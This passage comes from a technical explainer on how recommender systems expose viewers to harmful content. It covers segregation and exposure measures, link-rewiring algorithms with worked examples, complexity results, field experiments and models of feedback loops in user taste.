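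|---|---|---|
| Highest segregation score | 3.7 | 20 |
| Average exposure from a harmful start | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Average exposure from a neutral start | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Average exposure, all ten videos weighted equally | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Average exposure if 5% of sessions start on harmful videos | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The second system looks worse with equal weights because 30% of the videos are harmful. If only 5% of sessions start on those videos, it is better for the average viewer, because it does more to keep people who start elsewhere from reaching them. The two systems are equal when about 15% of sessions start on harmful videos. An outside researcher who can't tell whether the true share is above or below 15% can't say which system is safer on average.

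Viewers who start on harmful videos are still much worse off in the second system, and a regulator may worry about them most. A single average does not show this difference, so it makes sense to report exposure separately for harmful and neutral starts, along with the highest segregation score once someone has checked the labels used to compute it.

| Measure | Best used for | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
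| Highest segregation score | The worst case | One wrong label or closed group can determine the result |
| Average segregation score | A typical unbroken run from a harmful item | Ignores returns to harmful items and sessions that start on neutral ones |
| Bubble radius | Short sessions | Makes all very tight clusters look alike |
| Structural bias | Two opposing opinions that readers should see together | Treats a neutral item's distance from harmful ones as a fault |
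| Random walk controversy | Whether two camps hear each other's leading voices | Can be high even when links are random |
| Total exposure, equal weights | Graded harm across a whole catalogue | Gives too much weight to items where few sessions start |
| Exposure weighted by traffic | The average user | Hides a small group with very high exposure |

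## Replacing recommendations to lower the risk

A site with a cluster of harmful videos can delete them, or leave them up and change what it recommends beside them. Researchers call the second option rewiring: replacing one recommendation beside an item with another in the same position. In simulations on saved data, replacing a few dozen links often cuts the chosen measure of risk by half or more.

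### Keeping the lists relevant

Fabbri and colleagues ask how a site can make the highest segregation score as low as possible by replacing up to *k* links. Each replacement removes a link from one harmful item to another and puts a neutral item in the same position. They assume that viewers will click the new item as often as they clicked the old one.

Each list must also keep a set share of its relevance. Otherwise, the site could simply put a bread video beside every conspiracy video. Fabbri and colleagues measure relevance with normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which gives less weight to items further down the list. They divide the relevance score of the item in position *i* by 1 + log₂(1 + *i*), which is 2 for the first position, about 2.58 for the second and 3 for the third, then add up the results. The nDCG is the new list's total as a share of the original list's total.

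In the three-video example, A recommends B, C and a neutral video, in that order. If their relevance scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the original total is 0.99. If the best neutral video not yet in the list scores 0.6, replacing B with it lowers the total to 0.84, or 85% of the original, while replacing C with it keeps 92%. A floor of 90% would therefore allow only the replacement of C.

The same floor is much less strict for long lists. If all the items in a list are equally relevant, the top item accounts for 28% of the total in a list of five, 17% in a list of ten and just under 10% in a list of twenty. With twenty recommendations, a site could replace the top item with something completely irrelevant and still meet a 90% floor.

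The relevance scores are also only a model's estimates. No viewer has rated a list described as "95% as relevant."

### What one replacement does

Suppose a site replaces the link from u to v with a link to a neutral item. Viewers on u click the link in that position with probability *p*. The old and new walks are identical until a viewer clicks that link. After the click, the old walk has z(v) clicks left on average, and the new one has none because it ends at the neutral item. The score of any harmful item h therefore falls by z(v) times the probability that a walk from h ever clicks the new link.

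The fundamental matrix F supplies that probability. The replacement subtracts *p* from one entry of M_hh, the table of click probabilities between harmful items. For a change this simple, a formula that Jack Sherman and Winifred Morrison published in 1950 gives the new inverse directly:

F′ = F − *p* × (column u of F) × (row v of F) / (1 + *p* F(v, u)).

Adding up each row of F′ gives the new scores. Row v of F adds up to z(v), so

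z′(h) = z(h) − *p* F(h, u) z(v) / (1 + *p* F(v, u)).

Everything on the right comes from the original graph, so a program can test a replacement without solving all the equations again.

If the site replaces A's link to B, then *p* is 0.5, F(A, A) is 1.90, F(B, A) is 1.24 and z(B) is 3.71. A's score falls by 0.5 × 1.90 × 3.71 / (1 + 0.5 × 1.24), or about 2.18, to 1.53. The same formula gives new scores of 2.29 for B and 1.76 for C, so the maximum falls from 3.71 to 2.29. The table compares this with the other four possible replacements. The last column gives the total exposure, calculated with the seven neutral videos and 10% chance of stopping used earlier.

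| Link replaced | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest score | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 3.71 | 2.86 | 3.71 | 27.6 |
| A to B | 1.53 | 2.29 | 1.76 | 2.29 | 16.1 |
| B to A | 2.52 | 1.68 | 2.26 | 2.52 | 21.6 |
| C to A | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 21.9 |
| A to C | 2.44 | 2.89 | 2.22 | 2.89 | 21.5 |
| B to C | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 24.2 |

If C's link to A is replaced, every click from C leaves the harmful content immediately. But half of A's viewers still go to B and half of B's still go to A, so the highest score falls only to 2.60. Replacing A's link to B lowers both the highest score and total exposure more than any other single replacement. The second-best change is replacing B's link to A for lowering the highest score, and replacing A's link to C for lowering total exposure.

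The relevance floor can rule out the best change. If all three lists have the relevance scores given above, a 90% floor forbids every replacement in the top position. The best change still allowed is replacing A's link to C, which lowers the maximum only to 2.89. Replacing B's link to C as well lowers it to 2.00, and after that no allowed change remains. Without the floor, two replacements could lower it to 1.76.

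The new neutral item does not appear in the formula because the count stops at any neutral item. Fabbri and colleagues can therefore always choose the most relevant neutral item that is not yet in the list. The drawback is that their method does not account for where the new item leads, even if its recommendations go straight back to A.

### Why the best set of changes is hard to find

A program can find the best single replacement by trying every option, but with 1,000 replaceable links there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten links to replace. The effects of replacements also overlap, so combining the ten best single replacements may not give the best set of ten.

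Fabbri and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Their proof starts from one of these, vertex cover, which can be pictured as deciding whether guards can be posted in at most *k* towns so that every road between two towns has a guard at one end or both.

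The proof turns each road and each town into a harmful item. A road recommends the two towns at its ends. Every town recommends the same two further harmful items, which recommend only neutral ones. It takes two clicks to leave from a town and three from a road. If viewers are equally likely to click either link, replacing one of a town's links with a neutral item cuts the town's score to 1.5. A road's score then falls to 2.75 if one of its towns has changed and to 2.5 if both have. The highest score stays at 3 until every road has a changed town at one end or both. Replacing a road's own link lowers only that road's score, so changing one of its towns is at least as useful. A fast method that always correctly determines whether *k* replacements can lower the maximum would therefore also solve the guard problem.

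The same construction shows that no fast method can guarantee even 1% of the best possible reduction, unless fast methods exist for the whole family. If a method misses the few sets of changes that work, it achieves no reduction.

Adriaens, Wang and Gionis (2023), in *Minimizing Hitting Time between Disparate Groups with Shortcut Edges*, call this second result an artefact of judging a method by how much it reduces a maximum. They point out that the proof would also work if the score were the length of the shortest route out, with no random walk. Their argument is a good one, because with just enough guards to cover every road, the maximum falls from 3 to 2.75. A program that changed nothing would achieve none of that reduction, yet its maximum would be only 9% above the best possible.

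Both results also concern the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that work well on real sites' graphs. A more practical problem is that the maximum can stay the same even when a new link shortens some walks. Adriaens and colleagues describe five items in a row, each linked to its neighbours, with only the middle one neutral. A walk from either end takes four clicks on average to reach the middle. Linking one end directly to the middle cuts that end's average to two, but the maximum stays at four because of the other end. Linking both ends to the middle would halve the maximum, but a method that adds one link at a time and checks only the maximum would find no benefit from either link alone.

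### Lowering the highest score

Fabbri and colleagues use a greedy method that makes the best single replacement, updates the scores and repeats until it has made *k* changes or has no allowed change left. They tested it with a 90% relevance floor, making up to 50 replacements on the YouTube graphs and up to 20 on the news graphs.

On the YouTube graphs with five links per video, the highest score fell by over 40% within 10 replacements and stopped falling after about 30. With ten links, it fell by nearly 80%. It fell by at least 60% on every news graph, and on the October graph four replacements cut it by more than 80%.

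The table applies some of these results to sessions where viewers have a 10% chance of stopping after each item. As before, it assumes that every item in the worst cluster sends on the same share of viewers.

| Graph | Highest score before | Highest score after | Harmful items in a row before | Harmful items in a row after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 5 links, 10 changes | 589 | about 350 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
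| YouTube, 10 links, 50 changes | 719 | about 150 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| News, October, 4 changes | 335 | about 67 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| News, September, 20 changes | 30 | about 12 | 7.7 | 5.7 |

The largest percentage improvements therefore do very little for viewers who start in the worst place. The September news has the smallest starting score but the largest improvement in an ordinary session. On the YouTube graphs, the other harmful items' scores also tended to fall, which may matter more than the maximum.

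The comparison methods help explain why the greedy one works. One ranked all the replacements by their effect on the original graph and made the top ones at once, without recalculating the effects after each change. It did almost as well as the greedy method on YouTube because it made most of the same choices, so interactions between changes seem to matter less there than the theory allows. Another replaced links from the items with the highest scores and achieved little. An item can be very hard to leave and still lie on few other walks, in which case F(h, u) is small and changing its links helps almost nobody else.

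The relevance floor mattered most for short lists. With five links, the program ran out of useful replacements after about 20 when the floor was 80%, 90% or 99%, but could continue when it was 50%. With twenty links, the floor made less difference, probably because each item accounts for little of the list's relevance.

### Lowering total exposure

Gamine, a greedy algorithm developed by Coupette and colleagues, lowers the expected harm over whole sessions. It can replace any link, including links from neutral items to harmful ones, which the method of Fabbri and colleagues never changes. In the example, 10% of the clicks from the seven neutral videos lead to A. Redirecting all of those clicks to other neutral videos would leave the highest segregation score at 3.71 but cut total exposure from 27.6 to 8.3.

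If a site replaces i's link to j with a link to k, total exposure falls by

(expected clicks on the link) × (x(j) − x(k)) / (1 + *p* (F(j, i) − F(k, i))),

where x is the exposure of a session starting on that item, *p* includes the chance that the session continues, and F now covers every item. The expected clicks are the total over one session from each item. The bottom of the fraction corrects for return visits. If viewers who go to j tend to come back to i more often than viewers who go to k, the replacement also reduces the number of times anyone sees the new link.

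Ten sessions, one starting from each video, visit A 13.7 times in total. Viewers click through to B on 45% of those visits, or about 6.2 times. Replacing A's link to B sends each of these clicks to a neutral video with an exposure of 2.11 instead of to B, with 4.45, which lowers exposure by 2.34 per click. Multiplying this by the 6.2 clicks gives 14.5, and dividing by the correction of 1.26 gives the fall of 11.5 in the earlier table. The same ten sessions visit B only 7.2 times, so replacing B's links has less effect.

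The algorithm therefore favours links from much-visited items to items whose viewers go on to see a lot of harm. On the YouTube data, the number of visits was the better guide. A simplified version that picked the most-visited source first did nearly as well as the full algorithm, while one that first picked the target whose viewers went on to see the most harm did badly. Coupette and colleagues conclude that YouTube appears to recommend highly harmful content beside some very prominent videos. But the links are estimates based on a 2019 crawl, so this conclusion still needs to be checked against YouTube's actual recommendation lists.

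#### The guarantee and its conditions

Minimising total exposure is also NP-hard, even if every item has only three recommendations and is labelled either harmful or harmless. However, Coupette and colleagues prove that a greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction if the graph has enough "safe" items, from which no sequence of clicks leads to harm. The number of safe items must be at least the length of the longest recommendation list of any unsafe item. The guarantee holds because, with enough safe replacements, the changes have diminishing returns, meaning that a given change helps less the more changes the site has already made.

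About 80% of the paper's real-world graphs meet the condition. The ten-video example doesn't, because viewers can reach A from every neutral video. The guarantee also doesn't hold when there is a relevance floor, since the safe items may not be relevant enough to use. Strictly, it covers only a method that finds the best change at every step. Gamine might miss that change because, to save time, it first ranks candidates without the correction for return visits, then calculates the correction only for the most promising ones.

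Even where the guarantee holds, a greedy method can leave much more harm than the best possible set of changes would. If the best set would cut exposure from 100 to 10, the greedy method could cut it only to 43 and still satisfy the guarantee.

#### Results on YouTube

With 100 replacements, Gamine halved the total exposure on the smaller YouTube graphs while every list kept at least 95% of its relevance. On the graph with five links per video, 100 replacements change one link in 2,000. If antifeminist channels count as harmful too, the average number of harmful videos in a 20-video session falls from about 8.5 to a little over four. If viewers behave like the model, many would notice this reduction, unlike the cuts in the highest score.

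The large reduction in risk from so few replacements depends on how concentrated the links in these graphs are. It also depends on weighting every starting video equally, so a replacement could reduce risk more or less if real sessions start from some videos more often than others.

They also ran the method of Fabbri and colleagues on the same graphs. With relevance floors of 90%, 95% and 99%, Gamine did better on total exposure, the highest segregation score and the sum of the segregation scores. The older method stopped early because no single change could lower the highest segregation score any further. With a floor of 50%, the older method did better on both segregation measures, but Gamine still did better on exposure, sometimes by a factor of two. Gamine also scaled better, with a running time that grew roughly in proportion to the number of links, while the older method's grew roughly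 with the square of that number.

At the strictest floor, 99%, Gamine often replaces one harmful video with another that is equally or more harmful, because few neutral videos are relevant enough and the new video leads out of harmful content sooner. This lowers the expected harm in the model, but a platform might find it hard to justify adding a recommendation for a harmful video, such as one by a white supremacist.

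With no floor and five links per item, Gamine considers only the seven items with the lowest exposure as replacements, so it could send viewers from all over the site to the same seven items. A moderate floor avoids this, and on the YouTube data, a floor of 50% gave nearly the same reduction as no floor.

#### Weaker results on news

Gamine achieved much smaller reductions on the news graphs, and the relevance floor barely changed those reductions. Links in these graphs are less concentrated, so each replacement affects fewer sessions. Harmful and harmless items also link to each other more often, so fewer of the available replacements lead somewhere much safer.

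The method of Fabbri and colleagues hardly lowered the measure it was designed to reduce on these graphs, and it found no replacement in the two larger collections. On earlier news data, they had reported cuts of 60% or more. The results probably differ because the newer graphs contain several closed groups, all with the same maximum score. Opening one group therefore leaves the maximum unchanged, as in the row of five items, although the sum of the scores would fall.

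### Adding links instead

A web page usually has room for another link, so an editor can add one without removing anything. Haddadan and colleagues developed RePBubLik, an algorithm for adding links that help readers on one side of a debate reach pages on the other. They measure success by the fall in the bubble radius, the capped time before exit. If readers click the new link with probability *m*, clicks on the page's other links fall to a fraction 1 − *m* of their former number.

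At each step, the algorithm scores every page by multiplying its closeness by the expected *m*, where closeness is high if readers from many hard-to-leave pages reach the page quickly. It then adds a link from the page with the highest score. The link can lead to any page on the other side, for the same reason that the choice of neutral item did not matter above. Under mild conditions, the method guarantees a fixed share of the best possible improvement, but that share is at most about 15%. A faster version, RePBubLik+, lacks this guarantee. It measures closeness only once and penalizes pages that already have new links, so that the new links are spread across more pages.

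The researchers tested the faster version on eight networks of Wikipedia articles, Amazon books and political blogs. It usually needed fewer links than the alternatives to achieve the same improvement, and it often left no hard-to-leave pages. On the political blogs, however, choosing at random among the most central pages worked better. A standard tool for predicting missing links helped little and sometimes made matters worse, because it mostly suggested links between similar pages.

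Adriaens and colleagues offer stronger guarantees for adding links. Their greedy method comes within a chosen margin of the lowest average exit time that *k* links could achieve, but it may need many more than *k* links. In a network of 1,000 items, getting within 10% could take 23 times as many. For the highest exit time, their guarantee allows a result hundreds of times worse than the best when there are 1,000 items on the starting side. The proofs also assume that every link works in both directions, but recommendations are one-way. In tests on five small networks, their fast algorithm performed about as well as RePBubLik+.

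#### If people ignore the new links

Adding a link helps only if people click it. In *Improving Website Hyperlink Structure Using Server Logs*, Paranjape, West and colleagues (2015) looked at the 800,000 links that editors added to English Wikipedia in February 2015. In March, 66% of them received no clicks, and only 1% received more than 100. Adding many links to one page also did little to increase total clicks from that page.

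Haddadan and colleagues argue that website editors have little control over *m*, so their algorithm takes it as an input. But their experiments assume that a new link gets the same share of clicks as an average existing one, which is very optimistic given this evidence. A site could make better estimates from its server logs. Paranjape and colleagues use such logs to predict clicks on a link that doesn't exist yet, for example by counting readers who go from one page to the other indirectly.

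This objection applies less to replacing a link, because doing so also removes the harmful recommendation. Suppose the site replaces A's link to B, nobody clicks the new video, and viewers divide their clicks between the two remaining recommendations in the usual proportions. The highest score still falls from 3.71 to 2.79, which is about two-thirds of the improvement from a replacement that viewers click as often as they clicked B. This assumes that viewers don't search for B.

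### Using these methods on a live site

All these results come from simulations on fixed graphs. The YouTube recommendations date from 2019, and the newest articles are from 2021. A live site rebuilds its lists as new data arrive. If the relevance scores have not changed, the rebuilt list beside A will include B again.

Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed recommendations, and they plan to extend it to lists that a site generates as people browse. Coupette and colleagues describe theirs as post-processing, which suggests a simple remedy. The site can store its replacements and apply them again each time the recommender produces a list. That stops the same link from coming back, but it does nothing about a harmful video that someone uploads next week, so the site would have to repeat the whole calculation regularly. (Viewers' reactions to the new lists, and their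 effect on later training, are a separate problem.)

More recent work has mostly applied the idea to other problems. *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same replacement operation and Sherman–Morrison update to make disadvantaged groups more prominent in social networks. Its fast version handles a LinkedIn network of more than three million people in a few minutes, so size alone probably doesn't prevent rewiring. A survey, *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), still lists adding, removing and reweighting links among the main ways to reduce isolation.

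Another approach is to reorder each list as the site produces it. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) proposes having a language model compare recommended items in pairs and reorder them to reduce exposure to harm. Reordering can be effective when viewers mostly click near the top. In the three-video example, moving the neutral videos to the top of all three lists lowers the highest score from 3.71 to 1.82, and every list keeps at least 97% of its relevance under the relevance scores assumed earlier. However, reordering can't help where a list contains no neutral items, and those lists produce the scores in the hundreds.

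The closest thing to a live test made a much blunter change. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok to replace the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for two million users, while six million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, defined as those that attack or threaten minorities, mainly Muslims, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform.

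About half of the drop in exposure seems to have come from people watching less. Users with the random feed viewed 14% fewer posts overall, and the toxic share of what they saw fell by about 15%. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them, while those who had seen the fewest went from about 10 a month to 13. Random posts are about as toxic as the platform average, which is more toxic than what some users were getting before.

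Users also worked against the change. When they saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it, and Kalra concludes that they were seeking out posts that the feed no longer showed them. The most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. None of the rewiring models includes either response.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about rewiring because it discarded relevance altogether. A site that kept 95% of the relevance in every list would presumably lose far fewer users. But people who want harmful content are likely to look for it under either system. Rewiring should work best for viewers who drift into a cluster unintentionally, so a live trial would need to report their results separately.

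### Who decides what counts as harmful

Every method here steers users away from whatever someone has labelled harmful, including items labelled by mistake. A government or company could also label its critics' content harmful, and the algorithm would then isolate it just as efficiently.

Fabbri and colleagues reply that their approach involves no censorship, because it leaves all the content online and only limits the extra exposure the recommender creates. Coupette and colleagues concede that steering attention can have effects like those of censorship if someone pushes it far enough, and that someone could contrive harm scores to target content for political reasons or because of stereotypes about minorities. They argue that whoever controls the recommender can already do this by changing it directly, so rewiring adds no new risk of deliberate abuse. To address accidental harm, they recommend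 impact assessments and audits of the harm scores before and during use.

The defence is reasonable for a platform that acts alone. It is weaker if a regulator supplies the labels, because the regulator then gains influence over recommendations. As a safeguard, people could check the replacements by hand, since a hundred is few enough to review, and the site could publish each one with the harm scores that led to it.

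## Allowing for feedback loops

Every calculation so far has kept the links and click probabilities fixed, but both can change on a live site. The site retrains its recommender on clicks that its earlier recommendations helped produce, and viewers may come to prefer what they watch. An exit time computed from last month's data can therefore be wrong now, even if every link and label was correct at the time.

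### How the loop works

Suppose someone is watching a fake-cure video.

1. The recommender scores other videos and lists the highest-scoring ones beside it.
2. The viewer picks one, partly out of taste and partly because of its position in the list.
3. Watching it changes how much the viewer wants to see more of the same.
4. The site records the click as evidence of what the viewer likes.
5. The site updates its estimate of this viewer and, from time to time, retrains the whole model on everyone's clicks. The next lists come from the updated model.

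The random walks in earlier sections model only the recommended list and the viewer's choice from it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) adds changes in the viewer's taste. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a viewer's taste together with the site's estimate of it. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) lets tastes change under a recommender that has them as input and does not need to estimate them. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates retraining on everyone's clicks. None of the four papers computes a time before exit, but the models of taste suggest how the chance of leaving could change during a stay.

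### When staying makes leaving harder

Suppose a site picks each next video at random from a viewer's list of interests. The viewer starts with one neutral interest, and every harmful video they watch adds a harmful one. After *n* harmful videos in a row, only one of the *n* + 1 interests is neutral, so the chance of leaving is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of still being on harmful videos after *n* clicks is

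1/2 × 2/3 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1).

The chance that a viewer is still in harmful content after n clicks is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero, so every viewer eventually leaves. The average number of clicks before exit is the sum of these chances for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the expected time before exit is infinite even though half of the viewers leave on the first click.

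A viewer who starts with two neutral interests has a 2/(*n* + 2) chance of leaving after the *n*th harmful video. The chance of still being there after *n* clicks is 2/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Adding these chances from *n* = 0 gives the average number of clicks it takes to leave, which is 2. If the neutral interests have *a* times the weight of one harmful video, the average is *a*/(*a* − 1) clicks for any *a* above 1. It is 1.5 clicks when *a* is 3 and 11 when *a* is 1.1, so a small error in *a* can change the average a lot when *a* is close to 1.

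If the chance of leaving falls faster still, some viewers never leave. Exit is certain only if the chances of leaving after each video add up to infinity.

| Chance of leaving after the *n*th harmful video | Still there after 20 clicks | Eventually leave | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 every time | about 1 in a million | everyone | 2 |
| 2/(*n* + 2) | 1 in 231 | everyone | 2 |
| 1/(*n* + 1) | 1 in 21 | everyone | infinite |
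| 1/(*n* + 1)² | about half | half | infinite |

Suppose a researcher assumes that the chance of leaving is constant and estimates it as the number of exits divided by the number of clicks. Each record ends when the viewer leaves or after a set number of clicks. The table shows the average time before exit that the researcher would report.

| Records end after | True chance is 1/(*n* + 1) | True chance is 2/(*n* + 2) |
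|---|---|---|
| 1 click | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 clicks | 3.2 | 1.85 |
| 100 clicks | 5.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 clicks | 7.5 | 2.00 |
| True average | infinite | 2 |

In the first case, the estimate depends on how long the researcher kept watching. In the second, long records give the right average, but the constant model still predicts that one viewer in a million will stay for more than 20 clicks, when the true figure is one in 231.

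The difference is much smaller if viewers might close the site. With a 10% chance of stopping after each video, the average run of harmful videos falls from infinity to 2.6 in one case and from 2 to 1.7 in the other. Nearly all of the infinite average comes from sessions far longer than any real one. The problem would return if people who had watched many harmful videos also became less likely to stop.

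The same exit times can arise without any feedback. Suppose each viewer has the same chance of leaving after every click, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across viewers. The share still there after *n* clicks is again exactly 1/(*n* + 1), because the viewers most likely to leave tend to go first. Records of one session per viewer therefore can't show whether harmful videos draw people in or whether those who stay were always likely to. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to randomly vary what people see.

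### Tastes that run away

Jiang and colleagues describe a viewer by μ_t(a), their interest in an item or category *a* at step *t*, which is positive if they like it and negative if they don't. To study taste alone, they assume that the site shows the same item again and again. In the simplest version, interest follows the rule

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b.

The resting level is −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest returns to this level from any starting point. If k is above 0, interest moves away from it exponentially, and if k is below −2, interest swings around it more and more widely. With k at 0.1 and b at 0, interest grows 117-fold in 50 showings. A slightly negative k could describe a viewer who gets bored, and a positive k one who wants more of whatever they already like.

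They call interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In the weak form, it keeps passing any limit but may come back in between. Given some technical conditions, this happens if interest always has a chance of rising when it is above a certain level and of falling when it is below. Even interest that rose or fell on the toss of a coin would meet this condition. In the strong form, which is the one that describes self-reinforcing tastes, interest goes to an extreme and stays there. This also requires that steps be limited in size and that, at high and low levels, interest move outwards by at least a fixed amount per step on average.

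In the simulation, the site shows the viewer 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The viewer clicks an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is their interest in it. That interest rises by δ after a click and falls by δ otherwise. Each item has its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. The paper says that interest in every item must go to an extreme, but this is true only if δ is positive. If δ is negative, a click lowers interest and not clicking raises it, so interest keeps returning towards zero.

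Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed its lists to the five most strongly reinforcing items. A recommender that knew the viewer's interests exactly changed them faster than two standard methods that had to learn them from clicks. Adding some random noise to its choices sped up the change, because it found more of the strongly reinforcing items by chance. Larger amounts then slowed the change.

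Jiang and colleagues recommend that the site keep exploring at random and add new items at a steady rate or faster, so that it can limit how often anyone sees the same one. This remedy is less reassuring for harmful content, because a new video about the same fake cure probably continues the reinforcement. Their model also treats items as independent. They acknowledge this simplification, and Kalimeris and colleagues criticise it because collaborative filtering depends on similarities between items.

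If every harmful video raises interest by a fixed amount, the chance of refusing the next one eventually falls exponentially, which is fast enough that some viewers never leave. If that amount is 1 and interest starts at 0, about 30% of viewers would never refuse. If it is 0.01, the largest value in the simulation, practically everyone would eventually refuse. For an ordinary session, how much each video raises interest therefore matters more than whether interest could in theory keep growing indefinitely.

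### A recommender that follows a moving taste

In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, u_t is a list of numbers the recommender uses to estimate a viewer's tastes, and x is a list of an item's features. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives the item's score, *s*. The recommender predicts that the viewer will like the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and shows it with probability proportional to e^(βs). If β is large, the recommender nearly always shows the items with the highest scores.

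The viewer's real tastes are slightly stronger than the recommender predicts:

real chance of liking = predicted chance + γ α r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 s e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the viewer is influenced. For a positive score, α is one minus the predicted chance. For a negative score, α is the predicted chance itself, and the real chance is lower than predicted. With a score of 0.5 and γ at 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance and the real chance is 79%. After each response, the recommender adjusts its estimate to reduce the error. The average adjustment is

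u_{t+1} = u_t + η_t × the sum over all items of (chance of showing x) × γ α r(s) × x,

where η_t is the learning rate.

The main result is that, if the items' features vary in every dimension, the estimate u_t stays the same only when it is zero, which represents a viewer with no preferences. From any other starting point, its length increases at every step. If the features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score moves further from zero, so the viewer comes to like the liked items more and the disliked ones less.

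This result follows almost directly from how the model defines taste. Whenever the estimate reaches where the real taste was, the real taste is further out in the same direction, and the model has no underlying preference that would pull it back. The theorem also doesn't establish how fast the estimate grows, which the paper leaves as an open question.

Kalimeris and colleagues simulated 100,000 items, 1% of them problematic, and viewers who were already inclined to like the problematic ones. The chance of seeing a problematic item kept rising during the simulation, even when they cut the share of such items to 0.1%, so removing most harmful items may not prevent the rise. Slower updates of u_t reduced the effect. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones acted as a "bridge" to them. These ordinary items would count as neutral in a recommendation graph, so a walk that reached one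 would be recorded as an exit.

They also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, with about 37,000 people in each of two groups. If borderline nudity made up more than 25% of the videos someone in the treated group saw in a week, on average, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for that person. The treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, while likes, comments and other interactions in the treated group rose by up to 2%. The experiment shows that demoting content need not drive people away, but it does not test whether a feedback loop had strengthened people's tastes, since lowering the scores would reduce exposure even if tastes were fixed.

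### Tastes with an anchor

Chee and colleagues give each viewer an inherent taste, u₀, as well as a current one, u(t). After the viewer chooses an item v, the new taste is a weighted average:

u(t + 1) = β u₀ + α v + (1 − α − β) u(t).

The model tracks the expected value of this average over all the items the viewer might choose. In the experiments, β is 0.15, and α is 0.25 for harmful items and 0.5 for others. If the inherent taste is 0 and the viewer watches only a harmful item located at 1, the taste settles at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15), or about 0.63. Tastes in this model can't grow without limit, because an average always lies within the range of the values it averages.

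Feedback loops can still have more than one resting point. Suppose a viewer with an inherent taste of 0 chooses between a harmful item at 1 and a neutral one at −1, with α at 0.5 for both. If the chance of choosing the harmful item is 1/(1 + e^(−2u)), the viewer's taste, u, settles at 0 and half of the choices are harmful. If taste has twice as much influence on choice, so that the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−4u)), a viewer who starts above 0 settles at about 0.67 and makes harmful choices 94% of the time. One who starts below 0 settles at about −0.67 and makes them 6% of the time. Pushing a viewer's taste across 0, even temporarily, would therefore change where it settles.

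Chee and colleagues prove that the resting point is unique if taste influences choice weakly enough. With the 100 films and 12 taste dimensions in their experiments, their condition requires each film's initial score to be within about 0.0004 of zero, so viewers would have almost no preferences. The condition requires the product of the lengths of the film's and the viewer's lists of numbers to be small. Rescaling shrinks the film's list and enlarges the viewer's by the same factor, so it leaves this product unchanged and cannot make the condition hold, contrary to the paper's claim that it always can. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and tastes did settle in all the simulations.

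Chee and colleagues model a recommender that never shows harmful items, but whose viewers can ignore its suggestions and find harmful items elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the list that attracts the most clicks is also the safest, because it gives people the least reason to look elsewhere. If tastes change, a popular item can draw them closer to harmful content. Adding a penalty for harm doesn't change which list the site chooses if it still treats tastes as fixed. Chee and colleagues prove that repeatedly waiting for tastes to settle and then choosing the best list for them can perform arbitrarily badly.

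Their own method calculates how each change to the list would move the settled taste. They tested it by simulating the reactions of viewers whose initial tastes came from real film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if it had a "severe" rating in any category of IMDb's parental guide. For science fiction, the chance of a harmful choice was 3.7%, compared with 5.4% for a list chosen as if tastes were fixed, and viewers accepted the recommendation more often. For fantasy, repeatedly choosing the best list for the settled taste did as well as their method.

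Feedback loops are a reason for caution about rewiring. Earlier methods replace a harmful link with the most relevant neutral item, which may also be the one most similar to harmful content. This replacement ends the current walk through harmful content at once, but if users' tastes shift in response to what they see, it could make another such walk more likely.

Other models differ mainly in what limits the change in a user's tastes. In *T-RECS* (2021), a software package for simulating recommenders, each choice rotates the user's preference vector towards the chosen item without making the vector longer. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can respond to recommendations by clicking less. A user who always clicks ends up at a fixed mix of their initial opinion and the recommended one. A user whose clicking keeps declining returns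 to their initial opinion, and one who adjusts their clicking to how far their opinion has drifted can keep the drift within a chosen limit.

### Adding a taste profile to the state

A changing taste can go into the state in the same way as a viewer's previous videos. Let *s* be the viewer's profile and g(s, v) the profile after watching video v. The equation for the expected time before exit becomes

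z(u, s) = 1 + the sum of p_s(u, v) × z(v, g(s, v)) over all harmful items v,

where p_s gives the click probabilities for a viewer with profile *s*. If the profile changes at random, the equation uses the average over the possible new profiles.

In the three-video example, suppose viewers start out casual and click as before, but each click to another harmful video has a 20% chance of making them keen. Keen viewers stay keen and are half as likely to leave from each video, with their other click probabilities rising in proportion. For a keen viewer on A, the equation is

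z(A, keen) = 1 + 0.5625 z(B, keen) + 0.3375 z(C, keen).

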